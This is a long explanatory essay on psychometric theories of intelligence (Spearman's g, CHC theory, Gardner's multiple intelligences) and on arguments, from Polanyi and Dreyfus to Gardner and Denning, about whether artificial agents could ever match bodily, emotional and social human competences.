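# Whether human intelligence has types that artificial agents cannot match, and how to test for them

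## How psychologists divide intelligence and build tests of it

Psychologists have argued for more than a century over whether human intelligence is one ability or several. The argument now also bears on computer systems that converse, write software and steer robots, because if intelligence comes in types, these systems might match people in some and fall short in others. Some psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists think machines will never match certain human abilities, especially bodily, emotional and social ones. Others expect machines to close every gap, or attribute the gaps to how researchers compare people with machines.

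A nurse comes to check a drip and notices that the patient is frightened, though the patient has said that everything is fine. The nurse hears short answers, sees a hand gripping the bed rail, guesses that tomorrow's operation is the reason, and sits down for a minute. To match this, a machine would have to pick up the same signs, tell fear from pain or cold, work out what the fear was about, judge whether to speak, and perhaps touch the patient's arm without startling them. Some people would add that it would have to care. It is not obvious whether all this draws on one ability or several. Psychologists usually approach such questions by testing many people on many tasks and seeing which scores rise and fall together.

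### Test batteries and norms

A test battery is a set of standardised tests that a person takes together, usually with an examiner in the room. A widely used one for adults is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, now in its fifth edition (WAIS-5). Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cognitive Aging Revisited* that it yields five index scores: verbal comprehension, visual spatial ability, fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and processing speed. Seven subtests also combine into a Full-Scale IQ. Each subtest is a small, well-defined task. In the children's version, each index is based on two subtests, according to *Measurement Invariance of the WISC-V across a Clinical Sample of Children*. The verbal comprehension index, for example, uses Vocabulary and Similarities, in which the child explains how two things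 are alike.

A raw count of right answers means little without other people's scores to compare it with, so the publisher first gives the battery to a norm sample. The WAIS-5 sample had 2,020 people aged 16 to 90. *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* describes how closely the sample matched the 2022 US census in age, sex, ethnicity, education and region, with 180 people in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each band above that. The examiner converts a test-taker's raw score into a position among people of the same age, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 115 is therefore higher than the scores of about 84 per cent of that age group.

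An IQ thus shows how a person scored relative to a particular group at a particular date, and the average performance it is measured against changes over time. In *Adaptive Intelligence*, the American psychologist Robert Sternberg (2021) notes that scores rose by roughly 30 points over the twentieth century in every country that researchers studied, which is one reason publishers keep renewing their norms. Within one period, scores are very steady. When 186 people took both the fourth and the fifth edition of the adult scale, their two IQs correlated at 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. This is good evidence that the two editions measure the same thing, but it doesn't establish what that thing is.

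### Factor analysis and the general factor

The English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, proposed an answer in 1904. Spearman had collected the school marks of boys at a preparatory school, together with measures of their musical talent and of how finely they could tell two tones apart. These are the correlations he found:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
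|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every figure is positive. Boys who did well in Classics tended to do well in mathematics and also, less strongly, at hearing the difference between two tones. Factor analysis is a method for finding how few underlying dimensions would produce a table like this. In the simplest case there is only one. Each test then has a loading, a number for how closely it tracks that dimension, and the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings:

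correlation of A with B = loading of A × loading of B

Suppose the loadings are 0.96 for Classics, 0.88 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for mathematics, 0.68 for pitch and 0.66 for music. Multiplying two loadings gives the predicted correlation between those two measures. For Classics and music, the prediction is 0.96 × 0.66, or 0.63, which matches the observed correlation. All fifteen predictions are within 0.06 of the observed correlations. The largest error is for mathematics and pitch, where the predicted correlation is 0.51 and the observed one is 0.45.

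In 1904, Spearman named the shared dimension general intelligence, which psychologists now write as *g*. After correcting for measurement error, he put its correlation with Classics at 0.99 and with music at 0.70. Squaring these correlations shows that *g* accounts for nearly all of the differences between boys in Classics and about half in music. According to *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings*, researchers have since extracted a general factor from almost every set of intelligence-test data, although the correlations between subtests vary a good deal.

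Spearman's own marks also show that one dimension is not enough. Two Latin exercises correlated at 0.66 with each other and two French ones at 0.71, but the Latin exercises correlated with the French ones at only 0.59. He calculated that what the Latin pair shared overlapped by 74 per cent with what the French pair shared, and the rest was specific to one language or the other. Later research on the structure of intelligence has largely been a dispute about how to classify and rank these more specific components.

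Psychologists disagree about what *g* is. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, separates psychometric *g*, the largest source of shared variation in a set of test scores, from theoretical *g*, the unidentified brain mechanism that might produce it. When McGrew analyzed scores on 46 tests from 1,618 Americans aged 14 to 19, the tests' loadings on *g* ranged from 0.25 to 0.86, so *g* was strongly related to some tests and only weakly to others. John Carroll, the American psychologist whose methods McGrew followed, suspected that *g* had a biological basis but allowed that it might be a "mathematical artifact", while his colleague John Horn thought it was only an artifact.

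Carroll also thought that if scores on two tests are uncorrelated, the processes behind them are probably different, but that it is much less safe to conclude from correlated scores that the processes are the same. Good schooling, good health or patience with examiners could make scores for two quite distinct abilities correlate.

### Fluid ability, crystallised ability and the three levels

In 1943 Raymond Cattell, who had studied under Spearman, divided general ability into fluid and crystallised ability. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) gives the usual definitions. Fluid ability is performance that depends as little as possible on prior knowledge, as with a novel puzzle, while crystallised ability draws on what a person has learned, as in a vocabulary test.

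Crystallised and fluid intelligence peak at different ages. Winter and colleagues compared age groups in the WAIS-5 norm sample after adjusting for education. Verbal comprehension, the crystallised index, was highest at ages 45 to 54. Fluid reasoning and processing speed were highest at 20 to 24, the youngest group in the study, and from the mid-sixties onwards processing speed was more than one standard deviation below its peak. The study tested people from different generations once each, so part of the gap may come from how each generation grew up, but studies that followed the same birth cohorts over time have found much the same pattern. Ageing gives less clear support for other divisions. Visual spatial ability and fluid reasoning declined almost in step, although the standard map of abilities lists them separately.

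Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory takes its three-level structure from Carroll's 1993 synthesis of hundreds of data sets. The top level is *g*, or general intelligence. The second level contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning, crystallised knowledge, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. The third contains narrow abilities; those under visual processing include visual memory, spatial scanning and recognising an object from an incomplete picture. The counts depend on the version. *Giftedness*, a review of theories of exceptional ability, gives eight broad and more than 70 narrow abilities for Carroll's original, and 16 broad abilities for a later revision.

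The name "Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory" suggests that the three men agreed more than they did. Richard Woodcock, a test author, negotiated the label in 1999 so that people working on two overlapping test batteries could talk to each other. Cattell preferred several general capacities to a single *g*, and Horn rejected *g* outright. McGrew, who worked with both Horn and Carroll, reports that the label came to annoy them both. He wants psychologists to say "CHC theories", in the plural.

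Critics have raised a more serious worry, that the evidence is circular. One major battery was designed using the theory, and its scores were then used to confirm the theory. McGrew considers the objection out of date and cites an analysis of six different batteries, with more than 3,900 people, that supported the CHC classification of 65 out of 66 tests. That is a fair answer to that specific charge, but six similar batteries can confirm the classification only for the abilities they test, and these don't include skills such as responding to a frightened patient.

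### Theories of several intelligences

Other psychologists have started from the variety of abilities. In 1938 Louis Thurstone argued that intelligence consists of seven primary mental abilities, including verbal fluency, spatial visualisation and perceptual speed. Pothos and Widdows point out that a hierarchy resolves much of the apparent conflict with Spearman, since Thurstone's abilities can sit at a lower level with *g* above them.

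Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences is harder to incorporate. Gardner, an American psychologist, had spent years at a Boston hospital studying patients with brain damage, in whom a stroke might take away one ability and spare another. In 1983 he proposed seven relatively independent intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic (using the body to solve problems or make things), interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, naturalist intelligence (telling apart plants, animals and other natural things). The nurse's insight would count mainly as interpersonal.

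Test scores play only a small part in how Gardner decides what to include. Davis, Christodoulou and colleagues (2011), in *The Theory of Multiple Intelligences*, a chapter of which Gardner is a co-author, list eight criteria for an intelligence:

- It stands out in isolation in some people, such as prodigies, savants or stroke patients.
- It has a distinct basis in the brain.
- It develops at its own rate and along its own path.
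- It has plausible evolutionary roots, with forerunners in other species.
- People can capture it in a symbol system of the kind that schools teach.
- Psychometric tests lend it support.
- Experimental tasks can separate it from other intelligences.
- It has a core set of mental operations for its own kind of information.

Gardner has used these criteria to reject candidates. He considers humour a mixture of logical and interpersonal intelligence, and cooking a mixture of nearly all the intelligences. The philosopher John White objected that a psychologist with a different background would have chosen different criteria. Davis and colleagues defend the search as systematic but concede that the final decision involves some subjectivity.

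The main psychometric objection is that Gardner's intelligences do not appear to be independent. In earlier work with a colleague, Gardner accepted that significant correlations between them on appropriate tests would count against his theory. In *Beyond g*, Beth Visser tested this by giving 200 people two measures for each of the eight intelligences, with nonverbal measures for most of them. Waterhouse (2023) reports in *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth* that scores for most of the intelligences correlated with one another. Waterhouse adds that the theory still has no standard tests, so each researcher has to invent their own, and that nobody has found a separate brain network for each intelligence.

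Gardner answers that the tests were at fault. He says most of them rely on language and logic, whatever their titles, so their scores are bound to correlate. Gardner and Moran (2006), in *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory*, call for "intelligence-fair" assessment, which tests movement through movement and social understanding through social interaction. In the 1980s Gardner and others built such materials for preschool children and found distinct profiles in children as young as three or four. He then left test-making to others, saying it was expensive and led to labelling children. He does not deny that *g* exists, but he doubts how much it covers and suspects that it may partly reflect speed, obedience to instructions or motivation to do well on an artificial task.

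The reply has some force, since a written quiz about dancing is a poor test of dancing. But Visser's team had used many nonverbal measures, and they answered that correlations come from how people differ in performance, whatever medium the items use. Another study in Waterhouse's review gave 294 children both tasks from Gardner's own tradition and a conventional battery. It found no general factor across the two sets; Gardner's tasks formed one factor and the conventional tests another. This result fits poorly with a theory of separate intelligences and gives little support to a single *g*. Gardner (2025), in *Multiple Intelligences*, writes of "semi-independent" devices, a claim that modest correlations cannot refute. Until someone builds fair tests and gives them to large samples, the case for eight intelligences rests mostly on evidence from brain injuries and savants, and on Gardner's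 judgement.

Sternberg's 1985 theory divides intelligence into analytical ability for solving set problems, creative ability for solving new ones, and practical ability for dealing with one's surroundings. He objects that IQ items are abstract, strictly timed and emotionally flat, with a single right answer, while problems in life tend to be the opposite. He accepts that IQ still predicts a good deal, because most real problems have an analytical part. More recently, he has argued that intelligence lies in the interaction of person, task and situation rather than in the person, so somebody who reasons well in a quiet room may do much worse under stress.

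The newest of these theories is also the closest to the nurse's case. In 1990 Peter Salovey and John Mayer described emotional intelligence as the ability to perceive emotions and use them in thinking. Psychologists have since built tests of it, and McGrew notes a proposal to add it to CHC theory as another broad ability. The theory would then cover noticing fear as well as vocabulary and mental rotation.

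### Artificial agents

An artificial agent is a computer system that perceives, decides and acts. Many of today's agents are built around a language model, a very large neural network that engineers first train to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and then train further to follow instructions and work through problems. Many such models also take in images and sound. A chatbot is a model of this kind that people use through a text box or a microphone. In an agent that uses a computer, software passes the model a screenshot or the output of a command, the model produces a click, some typing or a line of code, and the software carries that out. This repeats until the agent finishes the task or gives up. Robots increasingly run on learned models too. These models turn camera images, and often a spoken or written instruction, into movements of arms, hands or legs.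 Engineers train them on recordings of people guiding robots by hand or remote control, and on practice in simulation. At the bedside, a chatbot could answer a patient who typed that they were scared, and with a camera and microphone it might notice the patient's short answers and grip on the rail, but only a robot could pull up the chair.

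## What "cannot match" can mean

Suppose a robot does pull up the chair and speak gently, and the patient calms down, but a nurse watching from the door says that no machine can do what nurses do. The nurse might mean that the robot did the job worse, perhaps because it missed that the patient was also in pain. Or the nurse might mean that the robot followed a script, while a person would have understood the patient's fear, that comfort has to come from somebody who could be frightened too, or that hospitals shouldn't leave frightened people to robots. People often treat these four claims as one, but each needs its own kind of evidence.

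| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance: machines get worse results | Under the same conditions, machines do worse than people on a fair sample of the tasks | A machine reaches the human range across that sample |
| Process: machines get equally good results in another way | Machines make different mistakes, or fail after a small change that would not trouble a person | Mistakes, reactions to changes and inner workings all resemble a person's |
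| Participation: machines cannot take part, because of what they are | A sound argument that being a person, or a living thing, is part of the competence | A description of the competence that leaves this out and misses nothing |
| Role: people should not give machines the job | Harm to those affected, nobody to answer for mistakes, or the loss of something people value doing themselves | Better outcomes with machines in the role, and people still able to correct them |

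The performance claim is the easiest to check, but testing it requires deciding which people to compare the machine with. Pothos and Widdows credit Alan Turing with noticing, in 1950, that critics may compare an average machine with the very best humans. They think the best humans are the right standard because they want to know what human intelligence is capable of. That standard suits a question about symphonies and physics. A hospital would instead want to know whether a robot nurse does as well as the nurses it can hire, and the robot might do so while falling well short of the best nurse on the ward.

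Chess shows that a machine can outperform people by a very different process, so a difference in process is no evidence of worse results. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, could evaluate about 200 million positions a second. No human plays like that. Pothos and Widdows argue that how an agent reaches a result has no bearing on whether it is intelligent, since the process depends on so many other things, such as what evolution or engineers built in. They may be right about the word "intelligent", but the process still matters to anyone who relies on the machine, because a system that works differently may go wrong where a person would not.

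A participation claim says that part of having a competence is being a certain kind of being. This is clearly true of voting, since only a citizen can cast a valid vote even if a machine can fill in the ballot correctly, and of apologizing for an insult, which only the person who gave the insult can do. Test scores can't refute a participation claim, so such claims are easy to abuse. For example, someone could define chess as a game between persons and conclude that Deep Blue never played it. One check is to imagine a machine and a person who behave identically and ask what the machine's version lacks. If a patient feels cheated on learning that a kind voice was a machine's, that is good evidence that patients care who is speaking, but it doesn't show that the machine lacked skill at comforting.

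The role claim is about what people ought to do, so it can hold no matter how well an agent performs. Even a highly skilled judge should not try a case against their own daughter. Evidence about mistakes and harm is still relevant to such claims, but people who agree on all of that evidence may disagree about how much it matters, for example, that a human answers for the decision.

### Current gaps and in-principle limits

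A performance claim may describe a current gap, meaning a shortfall at a particular date, or an in-principle limit, meaning one that no future machine of the relevant kind could overcome. Failures alone, however many, establish only a gap. An argument for a limit has to start from the nature of such machines, and several philosophers have tried to make one. A single clear success by a machine of that kind is enough to refute the claimed limit.

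People have a poor record of telling the two apart. Pothos and Widdows recall that Claude Shannon argued in 1950 that brute-force calculation would produce a weak chess player at best. In the 1960s, the Cranfield experiments found, to the researchers' dismay, that automatic indexing using only the words in each document beat indexing by expert librarians. In 2012 another group proposed the Winograd schemas, short questions such as what "it" refers to when a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it's too big. Computers were weak at them then, but by 2020 several systems had tackled them successfully. Pothos and Widdows also give an example of their own. On 1 March 2025 they asked ChatGPT to draw a chessboard set up for a game and got a stylish picture with the wrong contents. They repeated the request on 7 April, after an upgrade, and noted that newer versions were already more accurate.

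This history is a reason to distrust confident claims about limits, but it doesn't show that there are none. All of these tasks were easy to set and score, so engineers had a clear target to work towards, which they don't have for a task like comforting a patient.

The phrase "of the relevant kind" also matters, because many arguments about what "AI" cannot do are sound for one kind of system but fail when extended to all artificial agents. For example, a text-only chatbot will never carry a full cup across a room, but this doesn't show that a robot can't.

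### When a difference is one of type

More speed, memory, examples or practice would remove a difference of degree but not a difference of type. In his forecast, Shannon treated the gap between calculation and good chess as a difference of type, but it turned out to be largely one of degree once a machine was fast enough and had clever ways of skipping bad moves.

To divide human abilities into types, psychologists have used four kinds of evidence, and each has a weakness.

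- *Separate factors.* Scores within a group of abilities rise and fall together, and more or less independently of other scores. This works only where people differ. If nearly everyone can do something, there is hardly any variation for factor analysis to explain.
- *Separate breakdown.* One brain injury removes ability A and spares B, while another removes B and spares A. Both halves are necessary, since A might otherwise just be the harder of the two. The method can also split abilities very finely, and it gives no natural place to stop.
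- *Separate development.* Abilities appear at different ages or follow different courses. Sometimes the only reason is that adults teach one before the other.
- *Different mechanism.* The abilities use different information or operations. At a fine enough level, though, any two mechanisms differ, so somebody has to show that the difference changes what the agent can do or where it fails.

In *Multiple Intelligences in 2026*, an interview for a Chinese audience, Gardner gives most weight to evidence from brain damage, which he calls "crucial" to his theory. He would merge musical and spatial intelligence if he became convinced that they were highly correlated, and would separate logical from mathematical ability if they proved distinct. He says no experiment or set of experiments could prove the theory right or wrong, because it is a synthesis of many studies. But he would be prepared to revise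 it if he became convinced that some central mechanism routinely combined the intelligences, though he says he has found no convincing evidence of this. Evidence can therefore count against the theory, but he doesn't say how much he would need.

A calculator's arithmetic is the first of three simple cases that show what these criteria can do. People who are good at arithmetic tend to be good at other kinds of reasoning, but a calculator can do only arithmetic. Pothos and Widdows use this contrast to explain why people might call a brilliant human arithmetician intelligent but not say the same of a calculator, since intelligence implies some generality. Human arithmetic also meets the criteria for a separate ability fairly well. A brain injury can damage it and leave conversation intact, and children take years to learn it, mostly from teachers. The mechanisms differ too, since a person recalls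 memorised sums and carries digits while a calculator switches binary circuits. Yet the calculator easily outperforms people at arithmetic, so a difference in type doesn't imply that one side cannot match the other's results.

A pigeon can find its way home over more than 100 kilometres. Human test batteries have no factor for this only because people can't do it, so the missing factor isn't evidence about pigeons. If types are separated by mechanism, homing looks like a clear case of a separate type, because the bird uses cues such as the sun and the Earth's magnetic field where a person would use a map. A phone with satellite navigation gets its owner home just as reliably by a third method. Pothos and Widdows class homing as a "default competency", something evolution has given to most members of a species, and credit whatever intelligence it involves to the species rather than to the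 individual pigeon.

They put a person's walking in the same class. A stroke can take away walking and leave speech, or the reverse. Children start to walk at around their first birthday, without lessons. Walking works by continually correcting balance, which has little in common with solving a puzzle. It therefore meets three of the criteria, but it would barely register as a factor, because healthy adults hardly differ in it. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of many things that people say machines will never do, such as noticing that a friend is upset or handing over a cup without spilling it, so factor analysis is a poor guide to whether these abilities form a type of their own.

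Walking also shows that an ability can be separate without being intelligent. Digestion would meet most of the criteria too. Pothos and Widdows suggest that whether an ability counts as intelligent depends on the complexity of the task, be it language, mathematics or manual work. Their standard gives no reason to dismiss a skill merely because it is bodily, but they offer no way to measure complexity.

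Of the four criteria, mechanism carries over best from people to machines. Machines have no childhood development or strokes to study. Engineers can damage part of a network and see which abilities it loses, but the result shows how functions are divided within that network, which may be nothing like how they are divided in a brain.

### Gardner on artificial intelligence

Gardner's views on AI are worth sorting into the four claims because he concedes much of the performance claim. In *Who Owns Intelligence?*, Gardner, Furuzawa and Stachura (2024) consider his intelligences one at a time. They judge that language models already do as well as people, or better, in linguistic and logical-mathematical intelligence, and they think suitable systems could also show musical, spatial, bodily-kinesthetic and naturalist intelligence. They give little support for their judgment about bodily-kinesthetic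 intelligence. They assume that robots can and will use language models, and treat a robot carer as a computational system in physical form.

They were more careful about the two personal intelligences, understanding others and understanding oneself. They granted that programs already do skilful work in diplomacy, selling and therapy, but doubted whether a program's replies have the same "ontological status" as those of a "pinchable" human being who reflects on felt experience. They suggested that crediting a machine with understanding of itself could be a "category error", and pointed out that an actor can feign misery without being miserable.

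This is a participation claim, and it is stronger for self-understanding than for understanding others. An actor can feign misery without being miserable, but an actor who senses that the audience is bored has really sensed it. Gardner had earlier made much the same distinction in *AI and Diplomacy*, a post written with Shinri Furuzawa. Gardner expected that the better researchers understood how people handle one another's cues, the more likely programmers would be to make machines do the same, but considered self-understanding "far more vexed".

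Gardner's own theory makes the participation claim harder to defend. In *The Fate of our Species in an AI-Infused Planet*, Gardner (2026) still describes the mind as "a set of relatively independent computational devices". If interpersonal intelligence is a computational device, then a machine that carries out the same computation has that intelligence, whether or not it feels anything. To exclude machines, Gardner would have to add felt experience to the definition and explain why reading a frightened patient requires it.

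*The Personal Intelligences*, an entry in the online You On AI Field Guide, quotes Gardner as taking a step in that direction in a 2025 interview with Viblio. He says he has great difficulty accepting AI as a significant participant in the personal intelligences: "WHO would those selves or others actually BE?" In his view, AI can simulate the experiences, but only beings of flesh and blood with a limited lifespan can truly have them. The entry also argues that awareness of death gives dealings between people their moral weight, but this goes well beyond the words it quotes and is safer to credit to the guide than to Gardner. The quoted remarks are about who has the experiences, and leave open how well a machine could read or help someone.

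In his other recent statements, Gardner uses a different list, from the mid-2000s, of five kinds of mind that he said schools should develop. The disciplined mind masters a subject, the synthesizing mind combines material from many sources, and the creating mind comes up with new ideas that others can take up. The respectful mind treats other people properly, and the ethical mind works through dilemmas such as whether a lawyer should take a particular case. In *Five Minds…Rethinking Education in the Era of AI General Intelligence*, Gardner (2025) writes that AI already appears superior to humans in the first three. He adds that people may keep cultivating them, as they keep playing chess, but that AI will eventually do a more impressive job in nearly all cases. He supports this mostly with his own impressions, so it is better evidence of his beliefs than of what machines can do.

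Respect, on the other hand, "cannot and should not be downloaded to a device", he says, because a person would hardly be alive without regular, direct and sometimes surprising dealings with other people. That is a reason for people to keep practising respect, but it doesn't show that a machine would be bad at it. Just before this, he says that designers will "without doubt" build systems that treat people respectfully, so he has given up the performance claim here as well. The "cannot" might partly hold as a participation claim, because he describes respect as something we owe to other human beings, and a person can't meet that obligation by sending a polite machine. He doesn't develop this argument.

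On ethics, Gardner makes purely a role claim, one about what humans should decide rather than what machines cannot do. He would hold to it even if machines gave better answers. He does "not want to concede" the resolution of ethical dilemmas completely to machines, though he allows that their guidance may sometimes be "a good deal wiser" than most of the alternatives. He argues that humans are the guardians of the planet and of other living things, and must not give up that position. He adds that if somebody is going to destroy the planet, it should be human beings.

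Gardner has since paired "can" and "should" again. He told a forum in September 2025 that he doesn't believe for a minute that respect and ethics "can or should be consigned" to even the most intelligent machines, according to the Harvard Gazette's *How AI could radically change schools by 2050*. In the February 2026 essay, he extends this to our social, ethical and moral lives, no matter how smart or "perhaps even how wise" the machine appears, so his objection does not depend on how well the machine performs.

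The essay's support comes from Gardner's childhood in Scranton, Pennsylvania. One snowy Saturday in 1955 he was the only person to turn up at the temple, and the rabbi went through the whole service anyway, explaining that "God does not count house". Gardner credits that morning, and years in the Scouts, with much of his sense of duty. The story is good evidence that he got his values by belonging to communities, but it doesn't show whether something could acquire good judgement in another way.

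By 2026 he was putting the point more plainly, telling the education analyst Rick Hess in *Keeping an Open—and Optional—Mind About AI* that the respectful and ethical minds "need to stay distinctly human". He also advised educators to decide what to "gift" or "consign" to AI and what to do themselves, advice that makes sense only for things a machine could take on.

Gardner's "cannot" can be read charitably as meaning that responsibility stays with people, whoever does the thinking. A parent can hire a nanny but can't hand over being the parent, and a citizen who follows a machine's advice is still answerable for the vote. On this reading, Gardner may well be right. But this would be a fact about responsibility, and it would hold even if a machine gave better ethical advice than any person.

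### Pothos and Widdows's four ingredients

Pothos and Widdows approach the question through achievements. They ask what it takes, besides language, to produce the things that set humans apart, such as symphonies and scientific theories, and arrive at four ingredients:

- *Invention*, which includes learning new skills, imagination, testing hypotheses and generalising. Their example is penicillin, where Alexander Fleming saw how useful an accident could be.
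- *Inference*, the ability to organise simple thoughts and pieces of information into a complex whole.
- *Self-awareness*, because a scientist has to know where their own understanding runs out, and so must distinguish themselves from their surroundings.
- *Embodiment*, because a body creates needs that drive behaviour, and puts its owner in touch with facts against which to check ideas.

They conclude that human intelligence does not differ in kind from that of many animals, since animals have everything on the list and lack only complex language. They also conclude that chatbots are limited only by their lack of a body and their apparent lack of awareness.

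Pothos and Widdows reach their conclusion about animals too easily. They call written language arguably the cornerstone of civilisation, so an animal without complex language lacks something they consider essential to the achievements in question. They could reply that language only multiplies what the other ingredients produce, but then they would have to show that animals have those other ingredients. One of them, "self-awareness", would have to cover very different abilities. Gardner and colleagues list magpies, dolphins and cleaner wrasse among the animals that have passed the mirror test, in which an animal notices a mark on its own body in a mirror. Noticing a mark requires much less than knowing what one's theory fails to explain. Pothos and Widdows also find no evidence that animals do science, and think that animals reach new techniques only by gradual trial and error. These may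 all be differences of degree, but Pothos and Widdows chose ingredients that come in degrees, so almost any two creatures compared on them will differ only by degree.

Pothos and Widdows's conclusion about chatbots doesn't quite fit their own discussion, where they doubt that chatbots can invent because, they say, a chatbot's novel output tends to be wrong. That brings the ingredients in question to three of the four, but their summary mentions only two. The best way to reconcile the two passages is to treat the doubt about invention as a consequence of having no body. A system without a body has no needs, and without needs it has no curiosity. Need and curiosity together drive invention. Pothos and Widdows say most of this but never set it out as a single argument. The argument makes their view testable, because one sound invention by a system with no body would refute it. Gardner must already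 reject the argument, since he credits AI with creative skills equal to those of Nobel Prize winners.

Requiring a body also raises problems. Pothos and Widdows first say that a good notion of intelligence should have room for agents with "no embodiment at all", but later say that intelligence requires embodiment. They also hold that it doesn't matter how an agent produces intelligent behaviour. If we judge intelligence by scientific and artistic results, a body can be necessary only if those results are impossible without one, and we should find that out by looking at what systems without bodies produce.

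Even if both conclusions held, they would not establish a limit in principle on artificial agents. Pothos and Widdows do make a claim about type when they say that bigger and better chatbots alone will probably not lead to general intelligence, since more of the same would then not close the gap. But engineers can put a model in a robot, which has a body and a battery that runs down. Pothos and Widdows don't say whether a low battery would count as a need, or how anyone could tell that the robot was aware of itself. They qualify their claim about awareness, writing that chatbots lack it "that we know of".

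## Arguments that no machine could have some human competences

Pothos and Widdows describe what today's chatbots lack but leave open what a later machine might do. Other writers have argued that machines could never have certain human competences. Four of the best-known arguments start from the nature of machines or of learning. A fifth, probably the most common in conversation, starts from what machines have failed to do so far.

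### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi could ride a bicycle but couldn't say how he kept his balance. He pointed out in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that a cyclist may have an entirely wrong idea of how balancing works and still stay upright. People also recognise faces without being able to say how. The British police of the time kept 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features from which a witness could assemble a suspect's face, but the result was still only one clue among others. In some experiments, people saw nonsense syllables, a few of which came with an electric shock. They began to expect the shock at the right syllables but named the wrong ones when asked.

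Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, meaning that it shows in what people do although they can't fully put it into words. His explanation was that a person relies on many small clues while attending to something else, such as the road or a friend's mood, and loses the skill on turning to look at the clues themselves. According to Lowney (2026), in *AI and Body Knowing*, Polanyi thought that tacit knowledge separates people from machines, which work by explicit principles. That gives the following argument:

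1. Some human competences, such as playing the violin or calming a frightened patient, depend on tacit knowledge.
2. A machine can acquire only what somebody can state for it.
3. So no machine can acquire these competences.

The founders of AI accepted the premise about machines. In their 1955 proposal for the workshop that gave the field its name, they conjectured that every feature of intelligence could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it" (quoted in Bender, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus agreed that computers needed such descriptions, but denied that anyone could supply them for much of what people do.

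Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, named three human abilities that programmers had left out. People stay vaguely aware of a whole chessboard while thinking about one corner of it. They distinguish what is essential in a problem from what is incidental. They also understand an ambiguous sentence without going through every meaning it could have. Dreyfus thought more rules wouldn't help, because a program has to identify its situation to pick out the facts that matter, and has to pick out those facts to identify its situation. He concluded that two of his four areas of intelligent activity would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only prototype was the brain. His limit therefore applied to programmed digital computers and did not rule out other machines.

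Engineers then found a way around the need for descriptions. To teach a neural network to recognise faces, they give it photographs labelled with names. A training procedure compares the network's answer with the right one, slightly adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody states how to recognise a face, and nobody can simply read the method off the numbers afterwards. *Polanyi's Revenge*, a 2021 column by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati in Communications of the ACM, describes how AI moved from tasks for which people have explicit knowledge to tasks for which they have only tacit knowledge, once the internet made labelled examples plentiful.

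The network runs on an ordinary digital computer, so it does follow rules, but these are rules for multiplying and adding, and none of them is about noses. Alan Turing drew a similar distinction in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in reply to the argument that humans can't be machines because no rulebook covers everything they do. He separated rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, from laws of behaviour, such as the fact that a man squeaks if you pinch him. A person or a computer can obey laws of behaviour without having a rulebook for the task at hand. Bernard Williams made a related point about the programs of Dreyfus's day in *The New York Review of Books*. Their states were fully determined, but they contained no recipe that led inevitably to a solution.

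Driving is the clearest case of a failed prediction. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, quotes Polanyi's remark that no amount of theory about cars can replace a driver's skill. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, reports that both Dreyfus and the sociologist Harry Collins said computers would never drive, Collins because he thought driving in traffic required social knowledge. Computers now drive cars, but Lowney still thinks Dreyfus and Collins were right that such skills can't be reduced to explicit instructions. He compares a network in training to a karate student who, after months of correction, suddenly learns to punch with the power of the hips. On this view, the network has something like tacit knowledge, which stays tacit even when the network succeeds.

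Cheng (2026) goes further in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, arguing that no set of if-then rules can capture variables that all depend on one another, but that a person or a network can learn them through practice. His example is Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese story, whose best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last cut. Cheng also offers a proof that readable rules can't describe everything a language model does. Such rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers wrote in the 1980s by interviewing specialists, and expert systems are weaker than language models. The proof fails because we know only that the expert systems people actually wrote were weaker, and nobody has tried one with billions of rules. Still,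 machines have acquired a great deal that nobody managed to write down, which is enough to answer Dreyfus.

Polanyi's own account of teaching also suggests that a pupil needs examples, practice and correction to learn a skill, but not a full description of it. He wrote that a teacher's instructions always leave a gap, and that a pupil who bridges it has discovered something the teacher could not tell them. Violinists have passed on their skill this way for centuries.

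### Denning on context and bodily feeling

The computer scientist Peter Denning, best known for his work on computer memory, knows how machines learn and still thinks the limit holds. Denning (2027), in *Turing's Mistake*, blames Turing for the belief that intelligence can exist without a body. *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, the publisher's announcement of the book, lists five domains of tacit knowledge that he says "elude machine learning":

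- common sense
- everyday dealings with other people and with our surroundings
- feelings and perceptions
- performance skills
- social and historical culture

Denning calls the obstacle "the representation problem". A computer can work only on what somebody has encoded in a physical form, and tacit knowledge is hard to encode. *Can Machines Be in Language?*, a 2024 column by Denning and B. Scot Rousse in Communications of the ACM, had applied this to training data. People are mostly unaware of their tacit knowledge and can't write about it, so a machine that learns from what people have written is unlikely to find it there. Denning has thus changed the proposed limit on what machines can acquire from what somebody can state to what somebody can record.

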